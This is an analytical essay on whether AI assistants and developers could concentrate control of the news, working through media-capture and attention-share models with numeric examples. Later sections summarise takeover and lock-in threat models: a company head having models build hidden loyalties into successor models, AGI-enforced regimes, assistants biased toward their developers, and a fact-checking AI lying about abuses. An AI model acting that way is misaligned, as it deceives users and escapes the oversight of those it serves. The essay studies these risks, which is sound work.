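# Could AI put the news under the control of a few, and could that be undone?

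## What controlling the news means and where AI enters

Control of the news is the ability to decide which news reaches people. Governments, newspaper owners and broadcasters have long shared this control, and search engines and social networks have had a part in it since the 2000s. Artificial intelligence is now changing who holds it. Newsrooms use AI to search documents, draft and translate, and platforms use it to rank stories. Some people get news from AI assistants, meaning chatbots and search tools that generate answers to questions, without visiting a news site. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build the leading models, and governments regulate, buy from and pressure these companies.

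Some people who study AI fear that these actors could gain lasting control of the journalism of a country, or of most of the world. That fear contains three claims: that news sources are becoming concentrated, so that a few organisations hold a large share of ownership, audience or citations; that someone controls what the public learns; and that nobody will be able to undo that control. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the next. A country can have concentrated news without anyone using it to control what the public learns, and a government can control the press for decades and then lose that control.

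Rose Hadshar makes a general version of the last claim in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches global problems and advises people on careers. Hadshar expects power gained through AI to reinforce itself, because those who have it can use AI to entrench themselves. Part of the worry is "epistemic interference", Hadshar's term for eroding most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar suggests that this could have an early point of no return. Hadshar also admits finding surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen, and the news is the obvious place to start looking.

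### One story and the gates it passes

Suppose a civil servant has an 80-page internal audit showing that the transport minister steered a road contract to a friend's company. Before a voter learns this, the information has to pass through a series of people, companies and systems, any of which can stop or change it. Media scholars call them gatekeepers.

The usual theory follows information through four stages inside a news organisation, namely access, selection, processing and distribution. *Rationalisation of the news* (Simon, 2025) draws on interviews with 143 news workers at 34 large publishers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany between 2021 and 2024, and found AI in use at every stage, though to varying degrees. The minister's story needs an extra stage at each end, because a source can become too afraid to contact a journalist, and an AI assistant can reword the story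 after journalists have finished with it.

**Gathering.** The civil servant has to dare to send the audit, and fear of discovery has always stopped some leaks. AI makes leakers easier to find. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account from the news site The Information that when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team feeds it to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' messages. The system picks out files that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the account rests on one unnamed source, but a ministry with searchable files could try the same thing. AI also helps reporters find stories. One American news organisation in Simon's sample trained a neural network to find laws hidden inside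 long congressional bills, which gave its reporters a new line of stories.

**Production.** The reporter now has 80 pages and a deadline, and asks a language model for a summary. If the summary leaves out the page that names the friend's company, the reporter may never learn that the page exists. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) describes how generative AI shapes both the information journalists encounter and the versions readers receive, and how it can make omissions harder to detect.

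The editor's loss in such a case is not obvious, because the editor still decides whether to publish. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) splits editorial authority into decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims count as knowledge) and responsibility (who answers for the result). With the faulty summary, the editor keeps the decision right and the responsibility, but some of the epistemic warrant has passed to a model. The paper argues that authority shifts inward, to models used in the newsroom's routine, and outward, to the platforms and vendors that supply them, and that the inward shift happens without anyone adopting it as a policy. It is an interpretive review of about 200 works, so it describes a mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect. Simon is more restrained about the newsroom itself, arguing that so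 far AI mostly gives publishers new ways to pursue goals they already had. Many of Simon's interviewees insisted that human judgement still decides which stories lead, though Simon adds that they might not notice, or might not disclose, a gradual change.

**Ownership and funding.** An owner can stop the minister's story without reading it, by replacing the editor or refusing to pay for the lawyers. Ownership can also change without journalists or the public having a say. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. AI companies are a new source of funding. CSIS's *Navigating the Risks of Artificial Intelligence on the Digital News Landscape*, a 2023 analysis from a Washington think tank, describes two early cases from July of that year. OpenAI paid the Associated Press for access to its archive, and it gave $5 million through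 the American Journalism Project for local newsrooms to try out AI. A newsroom that depends on such money has a reason to go easy on the company that pays it, though that alone is not evidence that any newsroom has done so.

**Distribution.** The story is now online, but most of its possible readers will see it only if a search engine, social network or app shows it to them. Platforms had this power before chatbots existed. In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking system in ways that made outside news sites less visible, and within six months traffic had fallen by 13% at BuzzFeed and 12% at ABC News, according to Comscore figures cited by CSIS. AI tailors the selection more closely to each reader. Publishers also use AI to recommend stories, and Simon's interviewees said its recommendations drew 10 to 30% more clicks than those of human editors, though Simon could not check this figure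 independently. The minister's story may therefore appear at the top of one reader's screen and be missing from another's, and no reader can see what all the others are shown.

Suppose a voter asks an AI assistant whether the transport minister has done anything wrong. The assistant writes a paragraph or two, either from current articles it finds by searching or from its training data, the text the model learned from before its release. The developer's choices partly determine which outlets the answer draws on, which facts it includes and whether it says the minister "faces questions" or "steered a contract". The developer trains the model, builds the search and can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. A page of search results shows that other accounts exist, but a single paragraph may not. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources,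 according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes the people who get news this way as a small but growing share of the public.

In the past, a story blocked at one gate could often get through another. If one newspaper declined the audit, the civil servant could send it to a second. Now one company's models can stand at several gates at once. The same firm may supply both the model that summarises the audit for the reporter and the assistant that answers the voter. *Shifting the Gate* (Hess and colleagues, 2025), which draws on case studies of European publishers, concludes that generative AI extends gatekeeping both upstream and downstream of the publisher. Simon likewise expects technology firms to gain both as suppliers of newsroom tools and as operators of the services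 where people find news, but found no single AI system that dominates newsrooms. A reporter who distrusts one summary can still ask another model or read the 80-page audit itself.

### Concentration, control and the use of control

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, or HHI. They square each organisation's percentage market share and add up the results. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm.

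Take a country in which five owners hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of the news audience:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same figure, here about 3.8. If the second and third owners merge, the shares become 40, 40, 10 and 10, the index rises to 3,400, and the equivalent number of owners falls to about 2.9. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page classes markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In such a market, the American competition authorities presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power, and this merger adds 750.

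Squaring gives large owners most of the weight. In the example, the biggest owner accounts for 1,600 of the first 2,650 points and the two smallest for 200 between them. That suits a competition regulator, but one popular and independent broadcaster can make a country's news look badly concentrated. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compares online news traffic across 77 countries. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners but an index of 1,877, because the BBC alone holds 40% of the traffic that could be assigned to an owner. Türkiye has 26 owners and a lower index, 1,360. If the index measured control, the Turkish government would have less hold over the news than the British government.

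It matters more who the large organisation answers to. Across 122 countries, Carragher and Carley found that press freedom tends to be higher where independent public broadcasters have a larger share of news traffic, and lower where state-captured outlets do. Both correlations are weak, at about 0.28 in magnitude, and the relationship almost disappears when the two kinds of outlet are combined.

The index can also miss control. Twenty newspapers with 5% of the audience each have an HHI of 500, which looks like healthy competition even if one government appoints all twenty editors and every paper carries the same line. Carragher and Carley deal with this by counting all of a country's state-controlled outlets as one owner. Their index makes no similar adjustment for outlets that share an AI supplier. If all twenty papers relied on the same model to summarise the audit, and the model left out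 the friend's company, the measured concentration would still be 500.

Control depends on whether people can get the news some other way when a gatekeeper refuses to pass it on. If an assistant leaves out the minister's story but most of its users hear it on television that evening, the assistant's developer influences the news but does not control it. The developer would control it if most people had no other regular source, or if the television newsroom depended on the same model.

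A company can also have control over the news without using it, or use that control for reasons other than politics. Facebook could have cut traffic to news sites in 2017 as easily as it did in 2018. Its aim in 2018 was to favour other kinds of engagement, not to bury a particular story. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a more specific aim in Canada in June 2023. Hours after Parliament passed a law that would make platforms pay publishers for news links, the company announced that it would end access to news for its Canadian users. In both cases, outlets lost readers or stood to lose them, so lost traffic alone cannot show that someone wanted to keep the public uninformed.

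### Who might hold the control

AI companies are the newest group that could control the news. They normally want people of every political leaning to use and pay for their products, and an assistant that hides a scandal everyone else is discussing loses trust. That commercial incentive is weaker when the news is about the company itself, its lawsuits or the laws that would bind it. Large platforms have already used access to news to bargain with governments. In 2021 Meta cut Australians off from news pages shortly before a similar law on payment for news passed, and legislators then amended the text so that, according to CSIS, neither Meta nor Google faced any binding duty. A company has less control over an open-weight model, one whose files it has published, because others can run and alter it.

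Some people own both AI and media businesses. Elon Musk's companies, for example, run the social network X and the AI model Grok. Such an owner can combine gates that would otherwise check each other, and may accept losses on a news business if it wins political favour for their other businesses. The risk of losing money by slanting the news, which restrains a company that sells only an assistant, may therefore not deter them.

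A government can use control of the news to hide its failures, weaken its opponents and stay in office, and it has tools that no company has: licensing, prosecution, security services and public advertising budgets. When a government or a private interest makes outlets serve it instead of their audience, scholars call this media capture. A government can capture an AI model without owning it, by threatening the developer with regulation or offering it contracts. Companies and governments often want different things, which gives some protection, because a ministry that wants to hide an audit must first persuade a company with no stake in the matter. That protection is lost if the company needs the ministry's permission for something else.

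### Three grades of irreversibility

"Irreversible" covers very different situations, and the evidence for one says little about another.

At the mildest grade, control is hard to undo. Money, political will or a court order could reverse it within several years, but would not restore everything that was lost. BuzzFeed had built its business on social media traffic, and in April 2023, five years after Facebook changed its ranking, it closed its prize-winning news division, citing a shortfall in revenue. Facebook could have restored the old ranking the next day, but that alone would not have brought the reporters back.

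Control of the news is more entrenched if nobody undoes it within a generation, say 25 to 30 years. By then, many of the journalists who worked under the earlier system have retired, and young adults have never known another. But the passage of time can also weaken control. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that death naturally limits how long any set of values or power structure persists, because rulers cannot fully determine what their successors will want. Control of the news that survives one leader may therefore still end under the next.

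At the extreme, control would be permanent. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call an institution very stable if it is very likely to last for a very long time, by which they mean at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in when the range of ways it could turn out in the long run shrinks sharply. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make such stability feasible, but they say much less about how likely it is.

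MacAskill points out that in some of the central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change things but never do, even though the term suggests a trap that nobody can escape. Someone who owned every news source in a country, for example, might be free to sell them. Readers are in the same position whether the owner cannot sell or will not. But if the owner could sell, anyone judging whether the control is permanent has to predict what the owner, and whoever or whatever comes after, will want. MacAskill also sees no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary cases in which early events shape later ones, so these grades are points on a scale. Historical cases can test the first two, but no press system has existed long enough to test the third.

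## Theoretical models of when a few gatekeepers can control the news

Whether a transport minister can keep an audit out of the news depends largely on how many organisations have to stay silent. Economists have modelled this as a bargain between a government and the press, and have calculated how many votes a single biased media owner could move in the worst case. Legal scholars have asked when relying on one source puts a person in that source's power. Most of this work is older than AI assistants, so applying it to them takes extra steps.

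### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model a country without censorship, where the government can suppress a true story only by paying news outlets to withhold it. The incumbent is either good or bad, and voters cannot tell which before the next election. The outlets cannot invent stories, but if the incumbent is bad, there is some chance that they all obtain proof. The incumbent makes each outlet a private offer, which it accepts or refuses. Voters then read whatever is published and vote. A single published report is enough to inform all voters, and the incumbent then loses.

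The government can reward an owner with cash, as it did in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, or with a policy that helps the owner's other businesses. The paper's example of such a policy comes from Italy, where until 2003 the carmaker FIAT controlled two of the three largest national newspapers and stood to gain from limits on car imports.

Suppose a government wants to suppress a story that ten outlets could run, and that being the only one to run it is worth 100 to any of them in sales and advertising. The government would have to pay each outlet 100 to keep quiet, even though each would earn only 10 if all ten ran the story and split the audience. Paying nine outlets achieves nothing if the tenth publishes, so the government makes offers only when it expects all ten to accept. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore assume that the other nine will keep quiet, and that it would have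 the story to itself if it refused. The total cost to the government is 1,000 with ten outlets, and would be 200 if there were only two.

The government captures the press if

n × τ × a < r

Here n is the number of outlets, a is the value of the exclusive and r is what staying in office is worth to the incumbent. The transaction cost, τ, is what the government must spend to get one unit of benefit to an outlet. The calculations above assume it is 1. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media without a structure that guarantees their independence, and low for owners whose other businesses could benefit from favorable regulation. They expect it to be highest for private companies with many shareholders, and think foreign owners may also be harder to influence.

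In the model, voters under a captured press never find out that an incumbent is bad, so they never remove one. Capture therefore helps keep the government that arranged it in office, which could be the start of an argument about lock-in. Data from 88 countries offer some rough support. Where the five largest newspapers had more than 75% of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. The authors call this evidence crude and do not read it as causal. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who stays for decades has time to concentrate the press.

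### Ten newspapers behind two assistants

Suppose the ten outlets reach their readers through two AI assistants. This is an illustration, not a result from Besley and Prat.

If nobody visits the newspapers directly any more and the two assistants choose from what the ten newspapers publish, the government can let all ten print the story about the minister and pay only the assistants to leave it out. If the exclusive is worth 100 to each assistant, silence costs 200 instead of 1,000, although the country still has ten independent newspapers. This cannot happen in the original model, which assumes that one published report informs every voter.

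More generally, the government can buy silence for the price of the cheapest set of gatekeepers who together block every route to the voters. If one newspaper keeps enough readers of its own to spread the story, the government has to pay that newspaper as well as the two assistants, for a total of 300. If eight newspapers do, the total is back to 1,000 and the government saves nothing by paying the assistants.

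The 100 is the weakest number in this illustration. An assistant's developer sells subscriptions and business software and may gain almost nothing from one political scoop, so its silence could be cheaper than a newspaper's. It probably also has many other interests that a government can reward, which lowers τ. But a developer caught hiding a scandal could lose far more than 100 if customers stopped trusting it. The illustration therefore shows that the number of newspapers can stop mattering, but not that the silence of two assistants' developers would be easy to buy.

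AI assistants could also make newspapers cheaper to silence. If people read an assistant's summary and never click through, an exclusive earns the newspaper less. If it earned 40 instead of 100, the government could silence all ten newspapers for 400 instead of 1,000.

### How many votes one owner could move

In this model, the news is either silenced completely or not at all, but a real owner usually controls only part of what voters hear. Prat's *Media Power* (2018) covers that case. It defines a media organisation's power as the ability to make people vote differently than they would after unbiased coverage, and derives an upper limit on that power.

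The calculation starts from individual voters instead of markets. If a voter follows four news sources, each gets a quarter of that voter's attention, and a source's attention share is its average over all voters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020), also by Prat, gives an example of why attention share matters more than market share. In a country of 20 million people, two television channels have 10 million viewers each. The first channel's viewers have no other source of news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources. The channels have identical ratings, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second has 18.75%. An owner who wanted to mislead people would much prefer the first channel, because its viewers get no news from anyone else.

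A country can have hundreds of stations and newspapers while most voters use only two or three of them. Measures of market concentration can miss this even when they cover a whole industry. Prat's 2015 draft of *Media Power* cites figures from 2009 that put the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of concentration, at 545 for American radio and 191 for the daily press, both very low.

The simplest version of the index takes an election between candidates A and B. Each voter remembers one news item and votes for the candidate it favours. Under honest reporting, a fraction σ of items favour B, so B's share of the vote is σ. Now an owner with attention share s reports only items that favour A. B's vote falls to (1 − s)σ, and A avoids defeat as long as that is no more than one half, which means as long as σ is no more than 1/(2(1 − s)). The owner's power is the largest honest lead for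 B that this bias can wipe out:

power = 2 × 1/(2(1 − s)) − 1 = s/(1 − s), up to a maximum of 1

For an attention share of 25%, the index is 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. A candidate who deserved to win by 33 points, 66.7% to 33.3%, ends up in a tie, because three quarters of 66.7 is 50. At a share of 50%, the index reaches 1, and the owner can decide any election. In the television example, the first channel has total power, while the second could overturn a lead of about 23 points.

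Prat's model is a worst case by design. The owner cares only about winning and will sacrifice money and reputation for it. Voters take the news at face value, do not switch away when it becomes biased, and cannot see how many items the outlet left out. The index also depends on how much voters remember. In Prat's example of a channel with a 25% share, it is 0.33 if everyone remembers one item, zero if everyone remembers everything, and 0.43 if memory varies between groups in the way that suits the owner best.

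The share of voters who can be misled matters even more, and nobody knows it well. Prat calculated that about 91% of voters were immune to manipulation, based on a study of how Fox News affected the vote as it spread through American cable systems. Another study of Fox News would imply that more than 80% were open to manipulation. The first figure reduces the power of the owner with a 25% share from 33 points to about 2, while the second reduces it only to about 25. The index is therefore much better for ranking owners than for predicting election results.

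AI assistants raise a further problem, because the attention people give an assistant could be credited either to the assistant or to the sources it draws on. Suppose everyone gives half their attention to one assistant, which draws equally on five newspapers. If the newspapers are credited, each has a 10% share and a power of 0.11, but if the assistant is credited, it has a 50% share and a power of 1. Prat met the same problem with news aggregators such as Google News and counted them as sources in their own right, noting that an aggregator free to change its algorithm has the same ability to affect reporting as any other source. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that can drop any newspaper's story, whereas each newspaper can slant only the news in its own 10% share.

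### People with one main source

An average over the electorate can hide individuals who are far more exposed than the rest. Miller (2022), in *Media Power Through Epistemic Funnels*, starts from those individuals and defines a person as being in an "epistemic funnel" if they get most of their information on some topic from one media company. The definition applies to each topic separately because someone might follow football through a dozen sources but hear about transport policy from only one.

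In Miller's account, a company has power over people when it can get them to do something they otherwise would not do by undermining their ability to form their own aims and plans. A columnist who changes a reader's mind with a good argument is not exercising power in this sense, because the reader is still thinking for themselves. Hiding one side of a disputed question is an exercise of power, Miller argues, because nobody can form a justified opinion on such a question without hearing from both sides. Miller calls the ability to hide a side in this way "skewing power".

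People can enter a funnel out of loyalty to a brand, but many enter by accident. Someone with no interest in politics might visit a social network to look at friends' holiday photos, see a little political news there and not look for any elsewhere. Someone else might follow a television show and two newspapers without knowing that one owner coordinates all three.

One objection is that anyone can leave, since another opinion is a few clicks away. Miller replies with the case of a person locked in a room who does not see a key within reach. This answers the objection for people who do not realise that anything is missing, but is less convincing for people who know they depend on one company and are content with that. Miller makes an exception for bias that people ask for. A politician who tells an intern to collect only arguments in favour of a bill is not in the intern's power, but would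 be if the bill had several versions and the intern secretly passed on arguments for only one. By the same logic, a user who asks an assistant for conservative commentary has chosen that slant, but not whatever else the developer leaves out.

A funnel alone does not give a company power over what someone believes. The person may be stubborn or may hear the other side in conversation, and the company may fear losing customers or provoking regulators. Miller thought that even the largest platforms would have to influence people subtly. Miller's essay is conceptual and does not estimate how many people are in funnels.

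### Where AI assistants fit the models and where they do not

In the bargaining model, one honest report can ruin the government's plan because a newspaper prints the same page for everyone. An AI assistant could tell users in the capital about the minister but leave the story out for users in the minister's own district. The government would then need to suppress the story only where the votes are close. Such a bias would also be hard to detect. Miller points out that when a company offers everyone the same selection, a few people usually notice a slant and publicise it, but this is much harder when each of millions of users sees a different selection.

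Omissions are easier to hide in an AI assistant's answer than in a newspaper. Prat notes that media power would be lower if voters could see how many items an outlet had reported. Readers can notice when a newspaper drops most of its political coverage. An assistant's answer looks complete whether it rests on two articles or twenty, and its citations list only the sources it used. In this respect, assistants are closer to Prat's worst case than are the television channels and newspapers the index was built for.

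The developer of an assistant can also change its answers to every user at once. A small team could suppress a story by editing the system prompt or the search ranking, whereas suppressing it in ten newspapers would require ten editors to agree, and any of their reporters might reveal what they had done.

These features are harder to combine than they seem. If the assistant hides the story from everyone, any rival or journalist can ask it about the minister and find the gap. Hiding the story only from certain users is harder to catch, but the developer then needs a model that does this reliably. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, takes the many cases of unintended chatbot behaviour as a sign that companies have only limited control over what their models produce. Selective hiding is therefore technically harder than hiding the story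 from everyone. How long that remains true depends on how quickly developers improve their control.

Newsrooms may also depend on the companies they report on. Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024), in *Between the cracks*, describe large platforms as turning from gatekeepers into suppliers of the digital infrastructure and AI that the media run on. They warn of "infrastructural capture", in which an institution that should hold a company to account cannot operate without that company's resources. Ten newspapers in that position might not each demand 100 to drop a story about their supplier, and some might drop it without being offered anything.

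### How AI could disperse control

The same models also support the opposite conclusion. Control weakens as independent routes to the public multiply, and AI could multiply them.

Rival assistants are the simplest case. If five assistants carry the news instead of two, keeping them all silent costs 500 instead of 200, and each could win users by answering a question the other four avoid. Asking a second assistant takes seconds, which is much easier than subscribing to a second newspaper. Some rivals will be run by foreign companies, which a government may find harder to reward.

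Open-weight models go further, because people other than the developer can change them. Peter argues that companies steer their models largely through alignment, the stage after the main training in which they teach a model which answers are acceptable. Redoing that stage costs far less than training a model from scratch. Online communities have removed the refusals from open models, and the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek without its censorship. Peter suggests that doctors could run a model that gives sound information on vaccines, and that governments could run one for voting information. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the bargaining model, in which the government has a motive to hide things. Peter concedes that the original training data still shape what a realigned model produces, and that serving a large audience requires expensive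 infrastructure.

In an extension of Besley and Prat's model, cheaper publishing makes the press harder to capture. Anyone can open an outlet by paying a fixed cost c. If outlets find proof of wrongdoing with probability q, a free press can support about qa/c of them. The government captures the press if that number is no larger than r/(τa), the number of outlets it can afford to pay. Suppose an exclusive is worth a = 100, the chance of finding proof is q = 0.5, office is worth r = 1,000, and τ = 1. The government can then afford to pay ten outlets. If opening an outlet costs 10, a free press supports only five, so the government captures the press. If AI cuts the cost to 2, a free press supports 25, which is more than the government can afford to pay.

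In the captured case, ten outlets would open instead of five, because each could expect to be paid for its silence. Having many outlets therefore doesn't prove that they are independent.

This is probably the best theoretical argument that AI will free the news, but it assumes that an exclusive keeps its value. That value affects both how many outlets can survive and how much each one charges for silence. Putting the two together, and ignoring fractions of an outlet, the press stays free only if

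q × τ × a² > r × c

Because a, the value of an exclusive, is squared, halving it cancels out a 75% cut in the cost of publishing. In the example, suppose AI cuts the cost from 10 to 2 but AI summaries cut the value of an exclusive from 100 to 40. A free press would then support ten outlets and the government could afford 25, so the press would be captured after all.

Cheap publishing also does little to uncover the audit. In another extension, where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, the government has to pay only those that found the story. A thousand sites that rewrite other people's reports don't increase what it has to pay, but they make the story much harder to contain once somebody has published it.

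Readers can also protect themselves by using several sources. If everyone relied on one assistant alone, its power on Prat's index would be 1. If everyone divided their attention equally between it and three other independent sources, its power would be 0.33, and with nine others it would be 0.11. AI can help by translating a foreign newspaper or explaining the 80-page audit to someone who would never have opened it. However, if the same assistant picks the newspaper, the reader's news still passes through a single gatekeeper. Miller discusses a remedy called "middleware", a proposal by Francis Fukuyama and colleagues to make platforms admit competing firms that would filter content for users. Applied to assistants, it would let people use one company's model and choose another company to select their news.

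More choice does not always improve the news. Besley and Prat acknowledge models in which extra outlets increase bias, because the bias comes from readers who like to have their views confirmed or from reporters with an ideology. Competing AI assistants might similarly give each user an account of events that confirms the user's views. That would be bad for politics, but it would not put the news under the control of a few.

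### What would have to be true

A few companies or governments could control the news through AI only if enough voters to decide an election had no regular news source outside a handful of assistants. Those assistants would also all have to leave out the same news, because they shared an owner or supplier, or because their owners could not risk offending the same government. The omission would then have to stay hidden until the vote, since one widely read report before then is enough to defeat it.

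AI can disperse control only if people use rival assistants and open-weight models, and these alternatives don't all depend on the same model or search index. Someone must also still earn enough from an exclusive to pay for the reporting, so the cost of reporting and publishing has to fall faster than the square of a story's value.

Both sets of conditions could hold in the same country for different people. According to survey data in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, older people, low earners and people who did not go to college tend to use fewer news sources. Most voters might compare several assistants and newspapers while a minority gets its news from only one company. If that minority were 10% of the electorate and nobody else used the company, the company's attention share would be 10%, and in Prat's worst case the company could overturn an 11-point lead.

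## The argument that AI could make control permanent

The models of media capture follow a story only as far as election day. A government that keeps the press quiet until the vote stays in office, but the models do not explain why the silence would hold through the next ten elections. Several people who write about AI and power have offered reasons why it might. They mention the news only in passing, but their reasoning adds up to an argument about it:

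1. Control of the news has ended in the past because insiders refused orders or leaked, outsiders reported what the controlled press would not, rulers died, rival powers intervened, or enough people coordinated against it.
2. Advanced AI could weaken every one of these checks.
3. People who control the news usually want to keep that control, and will use AI to do so.
4. Nothing new will end control as often as the old checks did.
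5. Control of the news could therefore last far longer than it ever has, perhaps indefinitely.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI could weaken every check, because a single working check may be enough to end control. The claim that nothing new will replace the old checks gets much less attention than it should.

### How AI could weaken the old checks

A minister who wants to suppress an audit needs help from people who might refuse. Even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). Large undertakings have so far needed many people, any of whom could resign, leak information or stall. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours. A ruler's dependence on other people would end if obedient AI could run the ministries,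 the army and the police. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) similarly expect AI to let an ever smaller group monitor a whole population without enlisting millions of citizens as officials.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how one person might secretly gain such obedience. The head of an AI company would tell its models to build a hidden loyalty to that person into the next generation, which would then build it into the generation after that. If governments bought those models, some of their own systems would obey somebody outside government. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but Hadshar's profile describes these as very basic and easy to detect. If the company lets them, auditors might also catch later ones by testing the models in many situations, studying their internal workings or searching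 their training data.

Totalitarian regimes have sometimes fallen when a dictator died, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a regime led with the help of AI would offer few such chances to end it. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the fullest account of how this could work, and MacAskill summarises it in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the essay for Forethought. In this scenario, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It gives the AGI authority over automated police and soldiers, and stores copies in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. The working copies' goals may drift as they learn, so the government occasionally reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of leaving the American constitution to the Supreme Court. Under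 such a system, a press law could keep its original meaning for 300 years.

MacAskill also imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate his personality closely and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A later government whose population was mostly AI systems might not need to censor anything, because it could design those systems to approve of it.

Rival countries can broadcast suppressed news across a border, or defeat the government hiding it. They could no longer do either if one country or alliance dominated the world. Even without such dominance, MacAskill thinks the pressure from rivals could fade if defence became so much easier than attack that no state could dislodge another, or if countries signed treaties that their automated armies enforced. Two governments might use such a treaty to keep each other's news out permanently. Each would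 have to verify that the treaty bound the other's AI, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle if researchers learn to read a model's goals from the numbers that make it up.

The public would still have any outside reporting that got through. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two opposite ways AI could leave people with few sources they trust. If only a few organisations can build the best systems, those organisations can use them to spread their own account of events. If everyone has such systems, people may encounter so many falsehoods that they return to a few authoritative outlets. Spreading AI widely therefore might not prevent central control. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine a government running a fact-checking AI that corrects most common misconceptions but gives false answers about human rights abuses.

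People who do learn the truth may be unable to act on it, because strikes and uprisings lose their force once AI does the work and the fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about the public's ability to learn the truth, because they expect AI to improve human reasoning on the whole, for example by checking facts and arguments faster than people can. But they also think that people surrounded by very persuasive AI might stop listening to arguments, including good ones. If that happened, publishing the whole audit in a newspaper could change few minds.

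### Epistemic interference and the point of no return

Epistemic interference, in Hadshar's sense, can be deliberate or unintended. Hadshar's profile gives four possible causes. AI companies and governments may keep their work secret, sometimes for good security reasons. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them. And people with superior AI may run lobbying or manipulation campaigns tailored to each member of Congress.

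The worry about an early point of no return is that people could lose the ability to stop a takeover before it happens. Most people would lose if a small group seized the government or bought control of it, so they have a reason to stop that, but they have to notice it in time. If they could no longer notice, they would have no defence against whatever came afterwards, perhaps years before anyone took power openly.

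MacAskill gives a more general reason to expect an early turning point, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. Their hold on power can become irreversible long before anyone has the technology to keep power forever. Control of the news would only have to last until the people in charge had better tools for keeping it.

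Hadshar admits that there is little research behind this part of the argument. The 80,000 Hours profile calls epistemic interference the least studied of three routes to extreme concentration, the others being power grabs and economic forces. Hadshar warns that the list of causes may omit important ones and include some that turn out not to matter. Hadshar also doubts that epistemic interference would produce extreme concentration by itself.

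Hadshar's profile includes a fictional scenario in which the three routes combine. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The American government, fearing China, puts all the country's AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with another company, Paradox, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger hear persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. By 2035 news analysis, government briefings and personal advice all pass through systems that the two companies control.

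Nobody in this story closes a newspaper or arrests a reporter. Citizens can choose between two companies' assistants, but both companies want the merger, so asking a second assistant does not help. This weakens the hope that competition will keep assistants honest, because rival developers share an interest in many of the laws that bind them. The scenario's weakness is that it leaves out foreign assistants and models that people run themselves, and assumes that the companies' employees would notice nothing, or keep quiet, for six years.

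### What AI could change about the news in particular

Most of the argument so far would apply equally to a bank or an army. Some of the things that make control of the news fragile are specific to journalism, and AI could change those too, though this is mostly conjecture.

Journalists can object to an owner's orders or leak them. Suppose a newspaper's owner orders staff to bury a story about a minister, and each person who knows about the order has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. If 100 people know, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, it is 10%. Replacing journalists with AI could therefore protect the secret even if the remaining staff were no more loyal than before. However, someone has to give the AI system its instructions, and a leaked copy of them would be better proof than a journalist's memory of a conversation.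 Developers could also train models to follow the law, which Hadshar's profile lists as a remedy, but an owner who kills a story usually breaks no law.

An assistant is also a source of news about the company that made it. Hadshar thinks assistants could come to favour their developers because the companies trained them to, or because nobody considered whether the training would have that effect. Either way, the bias could help to preserve itself, because an assistant that plays down a bill to break up its developer helps the developer keep the power to play down the next one. This is probably the most direct link between controlling the news and making that control last. The bias is also fairly easy to test for, by asking several assistants about one company's lawsuits and comparing the answers.

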